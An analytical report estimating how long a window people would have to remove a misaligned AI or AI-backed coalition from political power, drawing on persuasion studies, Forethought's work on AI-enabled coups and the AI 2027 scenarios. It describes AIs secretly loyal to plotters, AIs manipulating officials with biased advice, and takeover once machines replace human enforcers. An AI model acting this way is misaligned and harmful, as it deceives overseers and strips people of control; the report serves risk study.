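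Evidence about AI persuasion comes mostly from ordinary people with little at stake. In April 2025, the moderators of a debating forum on Reddit revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there to test how persuasive they were. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a trauma counselor. Users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers agreed not to publish their results. Nobody seems to have checked whether the people the comments persuaded went back to their earlier opinions.

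Officials, police and soldiers may well not defect in time. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read messages about public policy, some with a label saying that an AI had written them. Nearly everyone believed the label, but the labeled messages were about as persuasive as the others. However, such a label only identifies the author and does not reveal a hidden aim.

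People can keep a belief even after whoever deceived them admits it. In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. They then told the students that the scores were invented. Students given high scores still rated their own ability higher than students given low scores rated theirs. An official who learns that her AI adviser manipulated her might likewise stop using it but keep most of the opinions it gave her.

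Anger at the AI could therefore spread within days, while support for its policies might take months to fade, or might not fade at all. That anger might be enough to remove the AI as an adviser, but it would do less to bring down ministers whose policies still seemed sensible to the people carrying them out. Soldiers would have even less reason to act, because refusing a lawful order can put them in prison.

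### When the coalition no longer needs people

Defection is possible only while the coalition needs people who could refuse. Even dictators have needed soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the state, and some of those people have refused orders they thought were wrong. In a Forethought report from April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain that robots and AI systems loyal to one person would remove this check. The report is mainly about humans who use AI to seize power, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies. It adds that a coup might also succeed with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal and later took power for themselves. A misaligned AI adviser could remove the check by persuading ministers to replace their staff with machines it controlled, through a series of purchases that each seemed reasonable.

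A misaligned AI would not have to replace every official, police officer and soldier. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson estimates that secret loyalty to the plotters from 10% of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

Suppose a takeover needs a fifth of a country's forces, and only 5% of human soldiers would obey an order to join it. If machines make up a share *a* of the forces and all of them obey, the takeover becomes possible when:

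*a + 0.05 × (1 − a) = 0.20*

In this example, defections could no longer practically reverse the AI's hold on power once machines made up about 16% of the forces. The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that loyal soldiers stay in their barracks, which they might not do if they saw machines surrounding parliament.

Civil servants and other workers matter over a longer period. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. The officers could seize the capital by themselves, but running the economy took everyone else's cooperation. AI systems that collected taxes and kept ports working might have let them stay in power.

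By late 2026, no government had publicly replaced most of its soldiers, police officers or civil servants with machines. The replacement of soldiers has gone furthest in Ukraine's war with Russia, where a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in December 2024 with ground robots and drones and no infantry. But people controlled the machines remotely, and a drone pilot can refuse an order just as a rifleman can. Civil servants mostly use AI for research and drafting. Albania named an AI system, Diella, as its minister for public procurement in September 2025, but the prime minister remained responsible for it.

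A government can also lose potential defectors without automation. Roughly 300,000 people left the US federal civil service in 2025, most by resigning or retiring. When officials resign because they object to their orders, they can't refuse later ones, and their successors may be more willing to obey.

### Reasons the route may stay open

Armed forces usually buy new equipment slowly. In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program that was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. But Forethought argues that a war, or the fear of one, could lead governments to rush such systems into service without proper safeguards. A coalition that included the defense minister could also waive some of the rules that slow purchases.

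Buying from several suppliers could help too, and Forethought recommends it for military AI. If three companies supplied equal shares of the machines, one misaligned model would control only a third of them. By the calculation above, though, that would be more than enough for a takeover if the other machines did nothing, so the others would have to be able to resist. Systems from different companies might also share weaknesses if the same AI had helped to design them.

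Machines still need people to charge, repair and supply them, and those people can refuse to work. This limits how long a coalition could rule by force, but it is a weak defense in the first few days, because a fleet of charged drones with spare batteries could outlast a confrontation as short as the one in Moscow. The protection would also shrink if robots took over the repairs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. It adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

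AI systems might also refuse some orders. Forethought wants developers to train them to follow the law and to reject orders that would help a coup. At present, militaries design theirs to follow instructions and leave legal judgments to human operators. Commanders may be reluctant to buy a weapon that could overrule them, and it is hard to specify what it should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. Even a system that judged the law perfectly would keep obeying a coalition whose orders were all legal, whereas a civil servant who had seen her minister's transcripts could still resign.

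## Estimates of how long the window stays open

Soldiers and civil servants can refuse orders only while the coalition needs them, and few people have tried to estimate how long that will last. The most detailed estimates come from scenarios, in which forecasters invent a dated sequence of events to see whether each step could plausibly lead to the next. Writing a scenario doesn't prove its dates are right, but forecasters do have to state when people would lose control.

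### The last chance in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. The story has two endings. In the one the writers thought more likely, misaligned AIs take control of the world, largely by giving good advice.

In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that OpenBrain's best model is working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model. In November, a more capable successor persuades the committee to give it more autonomy. In December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress start consulting it directly, most of them for hours a day. The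 narrator says this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

Counting from November, the window is one or two months long. The visible takeover comes in mid-2030, when the AIs kill almost everyone, about two and a half years after the point of no return. In 2020, Kokotajlo had warned of such a gap. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that the AIs are in no rush and wait until they are almost certain to survive without people.

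In this story, the public learns of the danger before the AI has won over the government, but the response fails because the committee fears losing its lead over China. Two members could have reversed the result by changing their votes. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

### How the authors have revised their dates

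Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but that the median had moved later by the time they published. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a further delay in Kokotajlo's forecast. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

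By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judged that real progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The forecasters also made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model, because companies need time to retrain their systems before benefiting from new methods. Their forecasts assume that only technical limits slow progress, so government intervention could make it slower than they predict. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a plan without predicting that anyone will follow it, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do nothing.

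These revisions change when the window would open more than how long it would stay open. In the original story, nine months pass between the first superhuman coder in March 2027 and the last chance in December. At 75% of that speed, the same events would take a year, which is still shorter than most election cycles.

The number of competing companies may matter more. OpenBrain has a comfortable lead over its American rivals in *AI 2027*, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives it two strong competitors only a month behind. With several comparable AIs, officials could get a second opinion. But the AIs might also make a deal with one another, as the misaligned American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*.

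### The company head who becomes indispensable

The AI Futures Project's story about a company head who quietly takes over the world is closer to this report's subject, because he gains power mainly through persuasion. In July 2027, he worries that the government will push him aside. He secretly makes his company's AI loyal to himself, so the AI has the goals its developer wanted.

The president then creates an oversight committee, where the company head is only one of several members. When other members think about seizing more power, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Next, the committee and the AI persuade the government to put the country's AI computing power under a single project, which sidelines rival companies.

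By now, almost everyone ambitious in politics takes advice from the same AI. It helps all of them, but it writes slightly better speeches for the company head and his allies, and it fails his rivals at decisive moments. Favorable stories about him spread a little further on social media. A politician close to him wins the presidential election of November 2028 and makes him a special adviser. He replaces the president's other advisers one by one with his own loyalists, until foreign diplomats negotiate with him before they meet the president.

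The scheduled election comes 16 months after the story begins, and the new president takes office about two months later. People could still vote against the company head's allies at that point, but they don't know they have a reason to. The real window seems to be much shorter, because the story describes him as being in an essentially winning position once the AI is loyal to him, well before any voter or official could have noticed a change.

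Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a company head uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that no AI takes over first. A misaligned AI that was using the company head would look the same from outside, so its political timetable could be similar.

### Whether subtle influence could do so much

One reader of the story doubted that slightly biased news and slightly worse advice for rivals could multiply the company head's odds by more than ten. A tenfold increase in the odds turns a 0.1% chance into 1%, a 1% chance into 9% and a 10% chance into 53%. The reader thought the company head's starting chance was very small. The reader argued that TikTok could probably never have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in office, because the losers would have noticed that something was wrong.

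Others replied that the AI in *AI 2027* is far better at politics than any human. The reader agreed that such an AI would probably succeed, but still objected in the case of weaker ones. Another commenter thought that even a weaker AI could succeed if it matched the best human politicians, because it would consist of millions of copies working together. The story's author tentatively agreed. The AI would also know what everyone wanted, and the company head would start out rich and prominent.

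The experiments on AI persuasion partly support the argument about numbers, since the AI outperformed human debaters mostly by saying more, and saying it faster. But the scenario also requires specific people to take specific actions, such as a president appointing the right adviser. There is much less evidence that AI can cause such actions than that it can shift the opinions of large groups. Getting people to sign a petition is a small step towards influencing actions of this kind.

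If subtle influence is weak, a misaligned AI would have to act more openly or more slowly, and either would give its opponents a better chance of stopping it.

### Scott Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives much longer estimates in *My AI Opinions*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He sees a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after AGI arrives, and a 50% chance that this will happen in less than ten.

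Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster. An AI could also help with its own adoption by connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff. Regulation could slow adoption, although Alexander notes that it delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

His figures are a rough guide to how long a coalition would depend on human cooperation, because office workers can refuse to do a job only while they still have it. They don't cover soldiers, police officers or electricians, whose work couldn't be automated without capable robots as well. But a coalition might not have to wait until AI did half of all office work, because it could start by replacing workers at the few agencies most likely to resist.

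Alexander also estimates the time from AGI to a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. His definition includes cases where AI controls so much of the government and economy that people can't coordinate to change course. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years, 50% that it is under ten and 75% that it is under fifty, but calls the numbers hand-wavy. He thinks the easiest way to reach that point early is through an AI so persuasive that it convinces people not to stop it, which might happen before AI is in wide use.

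Alexander's estimate starts when AGI exists, but the reversal window opens when a coalition gains decisive influence. If that happened two years after AGI, his ten-year median would leave a window of eight years. An AI might also gain decisive influence before it could do 90% of office jobs, his threshold for AGI, in which case the window could be longer than he estimates.

### Few other estimates exist

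Other researchers discuss a point of no return without saying when it would come. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He recommends acting early because he thinks it may be impossible to know when they have lost it. Of the 15 ways of losing it that he lists, he considers four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The political influence of AI companies is in the first group, and society's dependence on AI is in the second. That influence can worsen the dependence, so a government that delays dealing with the influence may end up with a problem that is harder to undo.

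*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human skills by normal means. It leaves the timing of this threshold to future research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country before superintelligence arrives. They would then control the superintelligence too, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance. This suggests that the point of no return may come before superintelligence, but the paper doesn't estimate when.

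The explicit estimates range from a month or two in *AI 2027* to a decade or more in Alexander's list, and they come from a small group of people who have worked together. None includes a probability that anyone will remove the coalition before its power becomes irreversible.

### A reversal rate from past leaders

Past leaders offer a starting point for that calculation. Corrales and Stokes counted 20 exits among 27 leaders who eroded democracy, and these leaders spent nine years in office on average. That makes 243 years in office, and a reversal rate of:

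*20 ÷ (27 × 9) ≈ 0.082, or about 8% a year*

Corrales and Stokes don't say whether the nine-year average covers all 27 leaders or only those who left. If it covers only those who left, the rate also depends on how long the other seven had served. If they had served 15 years each, the rate would be 7%. Leaving out their years would give 11%, which is too high because nobody removed them in those years.

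If the rate stays constant until the point of no return, the chance that someone removes the coalition first is:

*1 − exp(−rate × years)*

Here *exp* is the exponential function, used because opponents can remove only a coalition that is still in power. The chance that they remove it before the point of no return is 56% if that point comes after ten years, roughly when V-Dem finds that quick recoveries become rare. If AI sped up 70% of the work tenfold, a ten-year consolidation would take 3.7 years and the chance would fall to 26%. If AI sped up 90% of the work tenfold, it would take 1.9 years and the chance would be 14%. If the point of no return came after three months, the chance would be 2%.

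At the past rate of removal, the window would have to last 8.4 years to give opponents an even chance of removing a coalition. To have the same chance within 1.9 years, they would need to remove coalitions more than four times as often as in the past, and within three months, about 34 times as often.

A coalition moving that fast would probably have to break the law openly, which should make people respond faster. If open lawbreaking raised the rate of removal tenfold, the chance of removing the coalition within three months would be about 19%.

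### Three cases

| Case | Time to the point of no return | Chance of removal first | What it requires | Checks that could still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | About 10 years | 56% | Fixed terms, vacancies and legal procedures still set the pace, and people still enforce the law | At least two elections on a four-year cycle, full court cases, regulators, defection |
| Compressed | 1 to 4 years | 8% to 28% | AI does most of the coalition's work, and the coalition has the votes to change rules that slow it down | One election at most, urgent court orders, withdrawal of the model, defection |
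| Weeks or months | About 3 months | 2%, or 19% if open action raises the rate tenfold | Machines that obey the coalition or its AI can already enforce its orders | A vote in parliament within hours, resistance by the remaining human forces, a supplier that switches the AI off |

The company-head story would be a compressed case if the election was the last chance to stop him. Alexander's median is close to the human pace, but he expects the technology to change far more in those ten years than it did under any past leader.

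### Why the shortest case needs machines

An AI might persuade 200 officials in only a few weeks, but persuasion alone would not close the window that quickly. To secure its power within three months, a coalition would have to stop the courts, the next election and any protests, and somebody would have to carry out those orders. As long as the coalition depends on police officers who might refuse, the point of no return has probably not come.

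Human enforcers would also raise a fast takeover's chance of failure far above 2%. About half of the coup attempts that Singh studied failed, and soldiers usually settle such attempts within days. A governing coalition should do better than outside plotters, but its chance of failure in an open confrontation might still be much closer to 50% than to 2%.

Davidson told AXRP that people who try to seize power today need a plausible ideology to keep their human supporters, which stops them from grabbing it too brazenly. He adds that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. Military robots might lack this objection. He thinks it might be completely legal under current law to program them simply to follow the president's instructions.

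For the window to be only weeks long, the machines would have to be in place before the three months began, perhaps because an earlier government had bought them for ordinary reasons. If the coalition spent years buying them after it had gained decisive influence, those years would count as part of the window, and the process would belong in one of the two slower cases.

In *AI 2027*, the last chance to stop the AI passes in December 2027, before the robot factories open. People could probably still have switched the AI off that month, but they never try because it is so useful and so good at politics, and robots later remove the option. The scenario therefore depends on persuasion that holds without a break until the robots are ready, which no experiment has tested.

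### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 10 years | 3.7 years | 1.9 years | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate | 56% | 26% | 14% | 2% |
| Only exits after which the erosion stopped | 46% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| Opponents need 8 months to notice | 54% | 22% | 10% | 0% |
| The AI's influence survives two-thirds of removals | 24% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
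| Twice the historical rate | 81% | 46% | 27% | 4% |
| Ten times the historical rate | Over 99% | 95% | 79% | 19% |

The fourth row makes the most difference among the pessimistic assumptions. It gives the chance of removing the AI's influence, while the first row gives only the chance of removing the leaders. The two-thirds share is the invented figure from the election example.

Late detection does little harm unless the window is short, in which case the AI's power may already be irreversible by the time anyone notices. Detection also matters more for removing the AI than for removing its human allies. Voters can throw out a government because of high prices without ever suspecting its AI adviser, but they are unlikely to remove the adviser without suspecting it.

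A constant rate also hides how much the chance of removal depends on when elections fall. Twelve of the 20 exits came from election defeats or term limits. There were roughly 50 elections, so about 24% of them ended a leader's time in office. The other eight exits work out at about 3% a year. On these figures, the 14% chance of removal within 1.9 years is an average of 29% for windows that include an election and 6% for those that don't. The 6% may be too high, because some of the eight exits were also related to elections. Evo Morales, for example, fell in a crisis over his attempt to be re-elected in Bolivia.

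New leaders also seem harder to remove. Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro each served a full four-year term before losing re-election. If hardly any of the 27 left in their first two years, the figures for short windows are too high for a coalition that takes power along with a new government.

The estimate is based on only 20 exits, so chance alone makes it quite uncertain. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13% a year, so the 26% figure for a 3.7-year window could be as low as 17% or as high as 38%.

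### Whether past leaders are a good comparison

An AI-backed coalition might be easier to remove than these leaders were, because people might be able to switch off the AI. The 27 cases may also omit some leaders who failed quickly. In Gultasli's interview *Prof. Corrales*, Corrales names two presidents who were removed by impeachment, Pedro Castillo in Peru and Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea. If neither is among the 27, adding both would raise the rate only to about 9%, since together they served a little over four years. Adding attempts that collapsed within days could raise it more, but those mostly involved open force, which a persuasive AI would avoid.

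There are stronger reasons to think the coalition would be harder to remove. Corrales told Gultasli that he has come to see very popular leaders as a danger to democracy, because they can use their popularity to capture the state. An AI that gives good advice would tend to make its government popular. Corrales also says oppositions usually split, which makes it harder for them to win. An AI that advised several opposition parties could encourage each to run alone, and this would be hard to distinguish from sincere advice.

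The removal rate also comes from leaders who always needed people to do the work, so it doesn't apply to a period in which machines are taking over that work. During such a period, the chance of removal would fall each year, perhaps long before it was low enough to count as a point of no return. The 56% figure for a ten-year window is more doubtful than the formula suggests, because it assumes the coalition is as easy to remove in the tenth year as in the first.
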